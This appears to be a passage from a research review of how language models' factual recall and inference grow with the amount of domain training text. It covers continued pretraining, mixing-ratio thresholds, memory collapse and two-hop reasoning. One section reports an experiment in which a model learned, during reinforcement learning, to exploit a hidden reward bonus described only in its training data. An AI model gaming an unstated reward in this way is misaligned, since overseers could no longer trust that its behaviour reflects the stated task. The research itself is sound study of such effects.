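The formula gives a curve that starts out straight, then slows down and finally levels off. An invented case with only two classes of facts makes the stages easier to see. A model starts at 40% accuracy and can gain at most 30 points. It learns half of the missing facts at a rate of 1 per 10 million tokens and the other half at a rate of 1 per 200 million. These rates mean that it has learned 63% of the fast class after 10 million tokens and 63% of the slow class after 200 million. With the dose x in millions of tokens, accuracy in percent is

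40 + 15(1 − e^(−x/10)) + 15(1 − e^(−x/200))

| Dose (million tokens) | Points from fast class | Points from slow class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 41.5% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 42.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.7 | 50.2% |
| 50 | 14.9 | 3.3 | 58.2% |
| 200 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 64.5% |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 14.9 | 69.9% |

At very small doses, doubling the dose nearly doubles the accuracy gain, from 1.5 points at 1 million tokens to 2.9 points at 2 million. This is because the model hasn't yet learned most of the facts, so almost every added text contains new ones.

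Between 10 and 200 million tokens, accuracy rises by about 3.3 points with each doubling, so the curve looks log-linear. The fast class has contributed nearly all of its gain by 50 million tokens, but gains from the slow class then replace it closely enough to keep the line roughly straight.

Above 200 million tokens, accuracy levels off toward a ceiling of 70%. Going from 200 million tokens to 1 billion still adds 5.4 points, but another fivefold increase would add only 0.1. An experiment that stopped at 200 million tokens would have shown a straight line with no sign of a ceiling. Extending that line would give about 72% at 1 billion tokens and 80% at 5 billion, both above the ceiling.

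Yang and colleagues needed three classes to fit their real curve. With x in millions of EntiGraph tokens, the fitted accuracy in percent is approximately

64.5 − 13.8 × 0.9989ˣ − 8.5 × 0.8961ˣ − 3.9 × 0.0546ˣ

The class worth 3.9 points is 63% learned after about 0.3 million tokens. The class worth 8.5 points reaches that level at about 9 million tokens, and the one worth 13.8 points at about 900 million. Because the classes are learned at such different rates, at least one is partly learned at almost every dose, which keeps the curve close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

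The fitted ceiling of 64.5% is an extrapolation, because the experiment stopped eight points below it. At 455 million tokens the model had gained only about 40% of the slowest class, and getting within one point of the ceiling would take about 2.4 billion tokens. The formula also has seven adjustable parameters, enough to fit most gently bending curves, so the close fit is weak evidence for the graph model.

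Yang and colleagues chose a logarithm for the middle stage partly because it matched their results, and they note that their proof would work equally well with other functions that keep rising while flattening out. The graph model supports a slowdown and a ceiling, but the log-linear stretch is an observation about this experiment.

Missing connections may not be what limits maximum accuracy in practice, either. Without continued pretraining, Llama 3 8B scored only about 60% when a search system supplied the relevant passages. Many of its errors therefore probably come from difficulty in answering the questions, which more domain text might not fix.

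### When the text causes the plateau

If accuracy levels off, the model may have run out of capacity for new facts, or it may have already learned most of what the text contains. Han and colleagues tested different kinds of text on the same model, which helps to separate these possibilities. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model, on up to 700 million synthetic tokens about the QuALITY texts, roughly 400 times the length of the originals.

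The team compared four existing recipes. Three of them (rewording, EntiGraph and Active Reading) produce documents. In Active Reading, a language model proposes strategies for studying an article and then rewrites the article using those strategies. The fourth recipe produces open-ended questions, each with a short explanation and an answer.

When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the training text itself, questions and answers with explanations raised accuracy faster per token than any of the documents did. Training on the answers without explanations gave poor results. Even with the explained answers, accuracy began to level off by 350 million tokens.

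The team then replaced the model that wrote the training text with Llama 3.1 70B, a much stronger model. Documents gave an average gain of 4.5%, while question-and-answer text improved by only 0.1% at 88 million tokens. All four recipes still levelled off. The best remained 4.6% below, in relative terms, the accuracy the untrained model reached with a search system, which implies an accuracy of roughly 62%.

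When two of the recipes were combined, with half of the synthetic text as questions and answers and half as Active Reading documents, accuracy kept rising log-linearly up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%. The model therefore still had capacity to learn at doses where either kind of text alone brought little further gain, so the earlier plateaus came at least partly from the text. The mixture also outperformed either of its components with Qwen3 8B and on medical and financial documents.

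Combining several kinds of documents barely helped, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. Han and colleagues attribute it to fact retrieval, which the model learns from questions and answers but hardly from documents. Another possible explanation is that the starting model was already instruction-trained. Long training on plain documents may weaken such a model's ability to answer questions, while question-and-answer text may preserve it. If so, accuracy levels off on documents partly because the loss of answering skill offsets new knowledge.

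The documents may also have repeated the same topics. Han and colleagues observed that rewording and Active Reading vary the style of a text but leave the choice of subject to the writing model, so the topics overlap heavily. EntiGraph varies the topics but produces documents in a similar style. In the graph model, a connection that the writing model seldom mentions has a very small aₖ, so the trained model learns it only at very large doses, and the curve looks flat long before it reaches its true ceiling.

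To address this, the team prompted the writing model to focus each Active Reading document on a particular question about the source. In the mixture with questions and answers, the focused documents gave a steeper log-linear curve and a final accuracy of about 68%. The advantage was largest at doses above about 175 million tokens, which would be expected if the ordinary documents had started to become repetitive.

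It is less clear why EntiGraph levelled off for Han and colleagues but stayed log-linear up to 455 million tokens for Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the text, and it was probably a better writer than either Llama model. The two groups also started from different models, and Yang and colleagues put five worked examples in the test prompt, while Han and colleagues used none. Any of these differences could have changed where the curve flattened. It is therefore too broad to claim that EntiGraph is log-linear, because the same recipe can produce different curves with another writer and another starting model.

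The mixed-recipe results don't show that accuracy will keep rising in a straight line, either. Accuracy in the two-class example was also nearly log-linear over a twentyfold range of doses, even though its ceiling was only a few points higher.

### An early dip

Accuracy can fall before it rises. In *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and measured its average accuracy on four medical tests after every 5 billion tokens. The average fell during the first 5 billion, then recovered and finished at 37.4%, slightly above the initial 36.2%. They ran the experiment five times and found the initial drop statistically significant. They saw a similar dip in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), and in OpenLlama-3B when they trained it on legal text.

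The model got worse at answering medical questions even though its perplexity on encyclopedia text about medical terms fell steadily throughout.

Guo and colleagues call this the stability gap, a term from research on image classifiers. They divide each update to the model's parameters into two parts:

G = α G_plasticity + (1 − α) G_stability

The plasticity part improves predictions of the new domain text, and the stability part preserves what the model could already do. Early in training, plasticity dominates and general skills such as understanding a question get worse. The model then makes more errors on the ordinary English in the medical text, which strengthens the stability part until the skills recover. In the earlier formula p × q, p rises as the model starts learning facts, but q falls temporarily because the model becomes worse at using them.

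Accuracy on common-sense tests also dipped and recovered, as this explanation implies. Replay, or mixing in general text, helped as well. With 50 billion training tokens in total, a replay rate of about 20% gave 39.5% on the medical tests, compared with 37.4% for medical text alone, even though the model saw less medical text. The gain was smaller at replay rates of about 10% (37.5%) and about 30% (38.7%).

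The learning rate could also explain the dip. The points on this curve are checkpoints from a single run of 50 billion tokens, in which the learning rate rose over the first 5 billion tokens and then declined. Measured accuracy was lowest at 5 billion tokens, when the learning rate peaked, and recovered as the rate declined. A separate run for each dose might have shown a smaller dip or none.

The peak learning rate may have been too high. The paper's appendix lists 3 × 10⁻⁴ for these runs, but Guo and colleagues later found that this rate lowered OpenLlama-3B's performance and that a rate ten times lower worked better. Yang and colleagues used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 60 times lower than the listed rate, along with replay and a separate run for each dose. They report no dip in the EntiGraph curve.

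The medical tests were also too hard for OpenLlama-3B. Three of them offer four options per question, and the model scored between 25% and 26% on each before training and between 26% and 27% afterwards. Guessing would score about 25%, so these scores could not fall much. Much of the dip in the average therefore probably came from PubMedQA, a set of 500 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. There is reasonable evidence for a dip, but this curve is of little use for judging how medical knowledge grows with the dose.

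The choice of text mattered more than the number of tokens. Guo and colleagues took the 5 billion tokens that most resembled medical encyclopedia text and mixed them with general text in proportions similar to the original pretraining data, so that about 82% of each pass was medical. Four passes, or 20 billion tokens in total, raised average accuracy to 40.7%. Training on 50 billion tokens of medical text alone had produced a much smaller gain. Both kinds of fall returned when they changed the size of the repeated set. With 10 billion tokens, accuracy dipped early, and with 1 billion, it started well but fell in later passes as the model overfitted.

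Sometimes the model doesn't recover from the dip. After the same kind of training, Llama 3 8B finished with slightly lower medical accuracy than it had at the start, although its perplexity on medical text was much lower. The team then trained it on practice questions for the tests, and its average rose to 76.7%, compared with 69.8% for Llama 3 8B trained only on the practice questions. This could mean that the model had acquired medical knowledge but couldn't use it until it was trained on the questions. However, more than three quarters of the difference came from one test, MedMCQA, where the scores were 81.4% and 60.0%. On MedQA, a test drawn from medical licensing exams, the difference was only 0.4 points, so the experiment is weak evidence of a broad gain in medical knowledge.

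### Collapse from repetition

Excessive repetition can cause a larger and more lasting fall. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this by measuring dose as the number of exposures per fact. They trained seven models from scratch, with 137 million to 3 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over exactly to continued pretraining.

The team took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as that the material of a bottle is glass. From a collection of educational web pages, they removed passages that mentioned all the parts of any one of these facts, which left 58 billion tokens. They used a template to turn each fact into a sentence, then inserted it at random places in the corpus 10, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the run. After training, each model answered a four-option question about every fact, and the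 team counted the option with the lowest perplexity as its choice.

Accuracy first rose with the number of exposures and then fell. At the highest doses, models did worse than models that had never seen the inserted sentences. Lv and colleagues call this memory collapse. They describe the curve with

P(F) = a · Fᵇ · e^(−cF)

where P is accuracy, F is the number of exposures per fact, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each model's results. The factor Fᵇ represents learning, which slows down as exposures accumulate. The factor e^(−cF) represents the damage from repetition, which is slight at first and overwhelming later. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

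a · F^(b−1) · e^(−cF) · (b − cF) = 0, so F = b/c

With invented values of b = 0.2 and c = 0.001, accuracy peaks at 200 exposures. It is 66% of that peak at 10 exposures and 62% at 1,000.

The formula is wrong far from the peak. It gives zero accuracy at zero exposures and nearly zero at 10,000, but a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Lv and colleagues concentrated their measurements near the collapse and gave less weight to distant points, so the formula is best used to locate the peak.

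Larger models peaked at fewer exposures. To predict the best dose for a large model from experiments on small ones, the team fitted a second formula:

F(C) = A / C^α + E

Here C is training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and A, α and E are fitted constants. In this formula, the best number of exposures falls as compute grows. But when the team enlarged the corpus to 75 and 100 billion tokens, the best number rose, even though a larger corpus also takes more compute. One set of constants therefore can't fit both changes, and an experimenter would need to refit the formula for each corpus size.

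The effect of model size fits with Wang and Kanamori's finding that larger models tolerate fewer passes over the same text. But the training settings may explain part of it. Lv and colleagues used the same settings for all seven models, and larger models often need a lower learning rate, so these settings may have made the largest models more prone to damage.

The inserted sentences took up little of the corpus. If each sentence was about ten tokens long, 1,000 exposures to each of the 28,108 facts come to 281 million tokens, or about 0.5% of the training text. Even 10,000 exposures make up about 5%. The models still saw nearly all of the general text, so a lack of general training is unlikely to explain the collapse.

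Lv and colleagues blame overfitting and the forgetting of earlier knowledge. The near-identical wording of the inserted sentences may also contribute. A model trained on the same sentence thousands of times can learn to reproduce it word for word without being able to use the fact to answer a question.

The EntiGraph result suggests that varied wording delays the damage. The synthetic corpus was about 350 times as long as its source, and the model was trained on it twice, so a typical fact may have appeared several hundred times. That is within the range Lv and colleagues tested, yet accuracy in the EntiGraph experiment was still rising at the largest dose. The comparison can't show how much of this difference comes from the wording, because Llama 3 8B had already completed its pretraining, whereas the models that collapsed were learning language and facts together.

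## When does accuracy stay flat and then jump?

Accuracy can stay near zero over a wide range of doses when the domain text is a small enough share of the training text. Gu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text and using the mixing ratio as the dose. The term "phase transition" comes from physics, where a small change in temperature turns water into ice.

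### The biography experiments

The biographies describe invented people, with details such as their university and employer, so a model can learn these details only from the biographies and will rarely guess them correctly. The team trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the design of Pythia, a family of open language models. Most were trained from scratch, so the biographies were part of their pretraining.

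A model with 70 million parameters reached 0.8% accuracy when biographies made up 25% of its training text, 7.3% when they made up 30%, and 58.1% at 45%. This looks more like a steep climb than a sudden jump. A model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero up to 30% biographies and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Its rise looks sharper, but the team tested this model in steps of ten percentage points, so the rise could have been spread across most of that interval.

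Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed mixing ratio, small models memorised very few biographies, but models above a critical size memorised most of them. Gu and colleagues contrast both results with earlier work on models trained only on dense collections of facts, where the amount of knowledge grew smoothly with model size.

### More exposures at the same ratio

One possible explanation for the flat stretch is that each biography appeared too few times in training. In two runs of equal length, a biography appears half as often at a ratio of 20% as at 40%. Doubling the length of the 20% run would make the exposures equal, so if only the number of exposures mattered, longer training would make up for a low ratio.

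Accuracy did not jump in these experiments. Gu and colleagues extended the runs at a ratio of 20% until the 70-million-parameter model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the 410-million-parameter model about 200 times. Both still scored close to zero. The smaller model's result is more convincing, because the larger model's 200 exposures may be too few.

Total tokens, unique tokens and exposures per fact would all be misleading units of dose here. A 70-million-parameter model with 3,000 exposures per biography learned almost nothing because four fifths of its training text was about other things.

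Nor did the scoring method create the jump, because validation loss (the loss on text set aside for testing) jumped too.

### Competition for limited capacity

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to the models' limited capacity. Because a model can't store everything, training pushes it to store whatever lowers its total loss the most. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items that have the highest value for their weight.

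Suppose someone's employer is one of 1,024 (2^10) equally likely companies. A model that hasn't stored the fact has 10 bits of uncertainty about the name. Storing it takes about 10 bits of capacity and reduces loss by 10 bits each time the name appears. Each stored bit therefore reduces loss by one bit per appearance, whichever fact it belongs to. If all the facts are equally common, storing the thousandth reduces loss as much per bit of capacity as storing the first, so returns are constant.

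Web text gives diminishing returns. A model first learns common words and grammar, which help with nearly every sentence, and later learns rarer patterns that help less often. Researchers usually describe this with a power law. If M is the capacity available for web text, the loss on that text is

L(M) = E + A / M^α

where E is the loss that no amount of capacity would remove, and A and α are positive constants. One more unit of capacity lowers this loss by αA / M^(α+1), which gets smaller as M grows.

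Let r be the mixing ratio and φ the number of times each fact appears per token of domain text. Averaged over the whole mixture, a bit spent on facts saves rφ per token, and a bit spent on web text saves (1 − r)αA / M^(α+1). A model that minimises its total loss starts storing facts only when the first quantity is larger than the second, which means

r / (1 − r) > (αA / φ) / M^(α+1)

Below this point, storing even one fact would raise the loss on web text by more than it lowered the loss on biographies, so the optimal model stores none. Longer training makes no difference, because the model sees the facts and the web patterns more often by the same factor. When r is small, r / (1 − r) is almost equal to r, so the critical mixing ratio falls as a power of model size (assuming capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters).

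Above the threshold, the model doesn't store everything immediately. Each stored fact takes capacity away from web text, which makes the remaining capacity more valuable there, and storing further facts stops paying once the two values are equal. If the facts take up H bits in total, the model stores all of them only when

r / (1 − r) > (αA / φ) / (M − H)^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues prove theorems of the same form, with one condition under which a model learns nothing from the domain text, another under which it learns everything, and a gap between the two. At a fixed mixing ratio, the gap is a range of capacities exactly H wide. The paper's abstract describes the best allocation as changing discontinuously, but in the derivation above it changes steeply but continuously, which also fits the results for the 70-million-parameter model better.

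In this example with invented values, both models learn the same facts, which need 40 units of capacity. The smaller model has 100 units and the larger one has 200, with α = 1 and αA/φ = 2,500.

| Mixing ratio | Facts stored, smaller model | Facts stored, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 7% | 0% | 44% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 33% | 100% |
| 30% | 59% | 100% |
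| 40% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model starts storing facts at a ratio of 20% and the larger one at about 6%. The larger model goes from storing none of the facts to storing all of them between 6% and 9%, because they take up only a fifth of its capacity. Testing it in steps of ten percentage points would show no facts stored at 0% and all of them stored at 10%.

An α of 1 exaggerates the effect of size. Studies of language model loss usually find values closer to 0.3. With an α of 0.3, doubling the capacity would lower the critical value of r / (1 − r) by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.

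The same inequality gives a critical model size for each ratio. In the example, a model needs a capacity of more than 150 units to store any facts at a ratio of 10% and almost 500 units at 1%.

The measured threshold ratio was slightly higher for the 410-million-parameter model than for the 70-million-parameter model, but the larger model also had more biographies to learn. When more biographies share the same number of tokens, each one appears less often, so φ falls and the threshold rises. These two curves alone therefore can't show how the threshold depends on model size.

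### How far the argument reaches

The argument assumes that a model makes the best possible use of its capacity, which real training may not achieve. A model trained only briefly could learn few facts and still have plenty of unused capacity. In the experiments, the flat stretch persisted even with very long training, which is the case the argument is meant to cover.

It also treats all facts as equally common. In real text about beekeeping, the temperature at which bees stop foraging might appear a hundred times as often as the name of a nineteenth-century hive designer, so the two facts would cross the threshold at different ratios. Accuracy on a test of many such facts could rise gradually even if the model learned each one abruptly, much as the different classes of facts in the EntiGraph formula add up to a smooth curve.

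A model can learn facts that make up only a small share of its training text. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, accuracy rose with exposures at first even though the inserted facts took up less than 1% of the text. The inequality allows for this because it depends on how often each individual fact appears, and each fact in a small set of one-sentence facts can appear often even at a low ratio. Their test was also easier than completing a biography, which requires the exact detail, because a model needs only a slight preference for the right option to choose it from four.

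If the argument is right, a developer who wants to keep a model from learning a domain wouldn't have to remove every document about it. For a small model, removing enough documents to push the facts below the threshold would work almost as well as removing them all. But a larger model could still learn the facts from the remaining documents, so a filter that works on a small test model might fail on the larger model the developer releases.

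The flat stretch can also mislead researchers running a dose-response experiment. Suppose they add beekeeping text at a ratio of 5%, increase the number of tokens a hundredfold at that ratio, and see no improvement. They might conclude that accuracy on beekeeping questions doesn't depend on beekeeping text, or that the model isn't capable enough to answer them. Either conclusion could be wrong if the same text would have improved accuracy at a ratio of 50%.

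### The same jump in a calculation task

Gu and colleagues also tested a small reasoning task in which the model calculates the slope of the line through two points. For (1, 2) and (4, 11), it has to divide the vertical difference, 9, by the horizontal difference, 3. Accuracy on this task jumped as it did on the biographies.

To do this well, a model has to learn a procedure that works on points it hasn't seen. It can't memorise the answers, because even with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99, there are almost 100 million ordered pairs of points.

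The capacity argument also applies fairly well to procedures. A procedure takes up capacity, and it lowers the loss whenever the text contains a problem it can solve. At a low mixing ratio, such problems are too rare to justify the capacity. The jump may even be sharper than for facts, because memorizing half of the biographies gives half the benefit of memorizing all of them, while a model that has learned to subtract but not to divide gets hardly any slopes right.

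In the two experiments, accuracy jumped both for biographies that a model could only memorise and for slopes that it had to calculate. Memorising facts is therefore not always gradual, and we cannot tell from a jump alone whether a model is recalling facts or reasoning.

The slope result also doesn't show that the jump came from general capability, because the models learned to calculate slopes from text about slopes and presumably wouldn't have learned to without it. A skill can involve reasoning and still depend on a narrow body of text. The hook-turn inference from the first section may be different, because models can practise picking out telling phrases in text about almost anything.

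### Plateaus that longer training ends

Accuracy can also stall because some of the training text lacks rare facts, a cause that has little to do with capacity. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) analyses training on a mixture of real and synthetic text. In real text, a few facts are very common and a great many are rare. The synthetic text in this analysis contains only the common facts, so a model can learn the rare ones only from the real text.

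The model first improves quickly while it learns the k most common facts, which both kinds of text contain. It then hardly improves, because the remaining facts appear so rarely. It improves again once it has seen enough real text to start learning them. Up to constant factors, the plateau starts at a sample size of k^β and ends at k^β / π, where β describes how quickly facts become rarer down the ranking and π is the share of real text.

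If the plateau starts at 1 million training samples, it lasts until about 20 million when 5% of the text is real, but would end at 2 million with 50% real text. If an experiment's largest dose fell inside the plateau, the model would appear to have learned all it could. Continued pretraining on synthetic text could stall in the same way if the model that writes the text leaves out minor details.

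Researchers can tell this plateau from the one in the biography experiments by training for longer on the same mixture. Longer training eventually supplies enough examples of the rare facts, but it didn't help the models that saw biographies at a ratio of 20%. Researchers can also train a larger model on the same mixture. It should do much better if capacity was the problem, but no model of any size could learn facts that were absent from the sample.

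### Thresholds in continued pretraining

A base model, unlike a model trained from scratch, has already learned most of what it needs for ordinary text, so one might expect it to learn new facts at any ratio of domain text to other text.

Gu and colleagues also tested continued pretraining, and the low-ratio problem remained. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 64 billion more tokens, 20% of which came from biographies. That is almost 13 billion tokens of domain text, about 28 times the size of the whole EntiGraph corpus, yet accuracy reached only 0.39%.

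Keeping only half of the biographies while leaving the ratio at 20% raised accuracy sharply, to 32.94%. In the inequality, halving the number of biographies doubles φ, because each remaining one appears twice as often. This has the same effect as keeping all of them and raising the ratio from 20% to 33%, which is enough to move a model across a threshold if it was just below one.

Adding more unique text can therefore lower accuracy. If researchers hold the ratio and training length constant and raise the dose by adding new manuals, each fact appears less often, and the model may drop back below the threshold. Nested samples don't prevent this, since the facts in the smallest sample also become rarer in the larger ones.

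The smooth curves in the previous section still need explaining. They may be smooth because most continued pretraining experiments use mixing ratios far above any of the thresholds, though none of these papers tests this. With about 10% replay, the mixing ratio is about 90%. Han and colleagues compared four proportions of question-and-answer text to documents and found that equal amounts worked best. But both kinds of text came from the domain, and general web text stayed at 10% throughout, so the mixing ratio never changed.

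At 90% domain text, as in the usual continued pretraining experiment, the mixture has nine domain tokens for every general one. At 25%, where the 70-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing, it has one domain token for every three general ones. The ratio of domain to general tokens, r / (1 − r), is therefore 27 times higher at 90%. Even at Guo and colleagues' highest replay rate, about 30%, medical text made up about 70% of the mixture.

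The high ratio probably isn't the only reason. Llama 3 8B is over a hundred times the size of the 70-million-parameter model, and 265 articles and short books take up very little of its capacity, so it might learn them smoothly at a much lower ratio. Most continued pretraining runs are also short, and in a short run the number of times the model trains on each fact may limit accuracy far more than capacity does.

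A fairly small experiment could test the explanation. Researchers would train copies of one base model on the same 10 million tokens of domain text, which keeps the exposures per fact fixed, and add enough general text to bring the mixing ratio to 90%, 50%, 10% or 1%. The longest run would use 1 billion tokens. If accuracy stayed near zero at 1% and rose steeply at some higher ratio, the high ratio would explain much of the smoothness of the curves. Roughly equal accuracy at all four ratios would count against the explanation, at least for that model and that amount of domain text.

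The answer matters for predicting the effect of withholding text. In ordinary pretraining, text about a subject such as Australian traffic makes up a tiny share of the training text, and a model might learn nothing about hook turns if that share is below a threshold. An experiment that continues pretraining on 90% domain text would probably not reveal the threshold and would instead show the model learning a little more from every added batch. It could therefore make a narrow domain look easier to learn than it is when the text is scattered through a web-sized corpus.

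The evidence for thresholds is still limited. All of the jumps in this section come from one team's experiments, mostly with small models and unusually uniform invented biographies, and no well-known independent replication exists.

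## Does inference improve along with recall?

The biography experiments measured recall. The EntiGraph experiment mostly did too, because its synthetic text often stated the links that the model would otherwise have had to deduce. An unwanted inference may require several facts that don't appear together in any document. In that case, recall and inference follow different curves, and inference can get worse while recall stays the same.

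### Several facts at once

Suppose the writer of a forum post pays a bridge toll with brass tokens, hears a horn at noon, can't buy fish on Mondays and takes off their shoes in the library. Each of these customs exists in several invented cities, but only Tarnholt has all four, so a model needs all four facts to identify the city with certainty.

If an inference needs k facts, accuracy is roughly

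accuracy ≈ s · qᵏ

where q is the chance that the model knows any one of the facts and s is the chance that it uses them correctly once it knows them all. This extends the formula p × q from the first section, with q now in the place of p and s in the place of the old q.

In the following invented example, recall is log-linear and rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in the dose.

| Dose (tokens) | Recall (q) | Two facts, s = 1 | Four facts, s = 1 | Four facts, s = 0.5 |
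|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 million | 60% | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 million | 70% | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 80% | 64% | 41% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 90% | 81% | 66% | 33% |

With four facts and s = 1, the first tenfold increase adds 7 points to inference and the last adds 25. A smooth recall curve can therefore accompany a steep inference curve without any sudden change in the model. The same arithmetic applies to exact-match scoring of a ten-token answer, but here the steepness is not an artefact of scoring, because a model that knows three of the four customs may still have two or three cities to choose from.

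Taking logarithms gives a way to check whether s stays constant:

log(accuracy) = log(s) + k · log(q)

If only recall improves with the dose, a plot of log inference accuracy against log recall is a straight line with slope k, the number of facts each question requires. A steeper line means that the model is also getting better at using what it knows. For example, if recall rises from 50% to 60% while accuracy on four-fact questions rises from 6% to 20%, the slope is more than 6, whereas better recall alone would give a slope of 4. On multiple-choice questions, the experimenter would first have to correct for guessing.

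### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that knowing one fact makes the model no more likely to know the others. This is wrong if all four customs come from the same guidebook. A model that knows either all of them or none will be right 50% of the time when q is 50%, instead of the 6% the formula gives. The same happens if the model knows everything about famous cities and nothing about obscure ones.

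It also assumes that the model needs every fact, whereas real posts often contain several clues that are each sufficient. If any one of four clues identifies the city, the chance that the model knows at least one is 1 − (1 − q)⁴, or 94% when q is 50%, so inference succeeds more often than recall. A developer would have to lower q to about 1.5% to reduce that chance to 6%, so a filter that removed most of the relevant text would achieve little.

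Inferences that need longer chains of facts are not always harder, either. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained only the vectors that represent these symbols, using statements that the first is smaller than the second, the second smaller than the third, and so on. Comparing two distant symbols takes more links than comparing two close ones, yet the models did better on distant pairs. Training had probably arranged the symbols along a rough scale, where distant ones are harder to confuse.

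Finally, a model can give the right answer without making the inference. In one test prompt, the model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It might answer "United States" only because her name and the country often appear together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

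### What each exposure adds

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both recall and inference. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a family of open models, and resumed pretraining while inserting passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some runs repeated the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps, and others used a new paraphrase each time.

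After every step, the team measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending of three kinds of sentence. The first kind came word for word from the passage, the second reworded it, and the third required the model to combine several of the passage's statements.

Inference improved along with recall, but by less per exposure. Each exposure produced gains on all three kinds of sentence, which then faded until the next exposure. The gains were largest for copied sentences, smaller for reworded ones, and smallest for sentences that combined statements. Gains on the sentences that combined statements tended to last longer, though, fading most slowly in five of the six comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter model.

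These figures don't measure accuracy, because a correct ending can become much more probable and still be less probable than a wrong one. The statements the model had to combine also came from a single passage, which later experiments suggest is the easiest case.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. However, a version that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion, so the extra general pretraining had not made the model learn new facts faster.

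Chang and colleagues also conclude that if a fact comes up so rarely that each gain fades completely before the next exposure, the gains never accumulate and the model won't learn the fact however long it trains. They extrapolated this limit from the rate of forgetting and did not observe it directly. But it would explain why longer training did not help the biography models at a low mixing ratio, while halving the number of biographies did, by making each one more frequent. Forgetting, rather than limited capacity, could therefore account for these results.

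### Acting on a description

Out-of-context reasoning means using information from training that is not in the prompt. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Taken out of context* by fine-tuning models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. They described one chatbot, Pangolin, as answering in German, and after fine-tuning they asked the models how Pangolin would answer a question written in English. The models had to reply in German without having seen Pangolin do so.

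The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, reached at most 6% accuracy after training on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with about 2% before this training. The team attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised accuracy to 17%. In another test, they kept the dataset size fixed and varied the share of paraphrases, and a share of 10% was enough to beat the original model. The number of exposures per fact was the same throughout, so a dose-response curve measured in exposures would not have shown the effect of paraphrasing.

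With enough data, even the smallest models could describe each chatbot's behavior as well as the largest ones could, but they were worse at behaving that way themselves. This was partly because small models were worse at the tasks even with the description in the prompt. In the formula, all the models had about the same q, but the small ones had a lower s.

Accuracy was lower still when the model had to combine two documents, with the best model scoring 9%. The training text described Pangolin as made by a company called Latent and, separately, as answering in German, but the prompt mentioned only Latent.

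Berglund and colleagues also ran a small withholding experiment. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on all the descriptions and another on a dataset without those of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of the training data. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The task was to write film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10 more, though the prompt didn't mention this. After 500 updates, the copy trained on the Pangolin descriptions was replying in German 88% of the time, while the other never learned to earn the bonus. In this toy case, withholding narrow text prevented the unwanted behaviour.

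### Joining two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a much larger gap between recall and inference. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 invented couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but the two facts about a couple were always in separate documents. For 450 couples, the training data also included a question that required combining the two facts, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. The team then asked the same question about the other 243 couples.

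The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the combined questions when they could reason in writing before answering, but all four performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

Two attempts to fix this failed. A model processes text through a sequence of layers, so it can join the facts only if it looks up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. In one attempt, the team forced Llama to store the facts in layers that follow this order. In the other, they trained it to represent the spouse's name internally while reading the question.

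Balesni and colleagues suspect that the intermediate name is the obstacle. The model learned "Hay" as an output when it read about Russ and as an input when it read about birthplaces, and its internal representations of the two may not match. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads it as ordinary text.

The model did better than chance when both facts about a couple were in the same document. But this may not be inference, because training on such a document can link Russ directly to Showing.

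Inference also succeeded when one of the two facts was real. For example, Llama was trained on the invented fact that a made-up person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so the formula with s = 1 predicts about 64% accuracy. Actual accuracy without written reasoning was roughly 20%, which puts s at about 0.3. For two invented facts in separate documents, s is close to zero, so s depends on how the model learned the facts as well as on the model itself.

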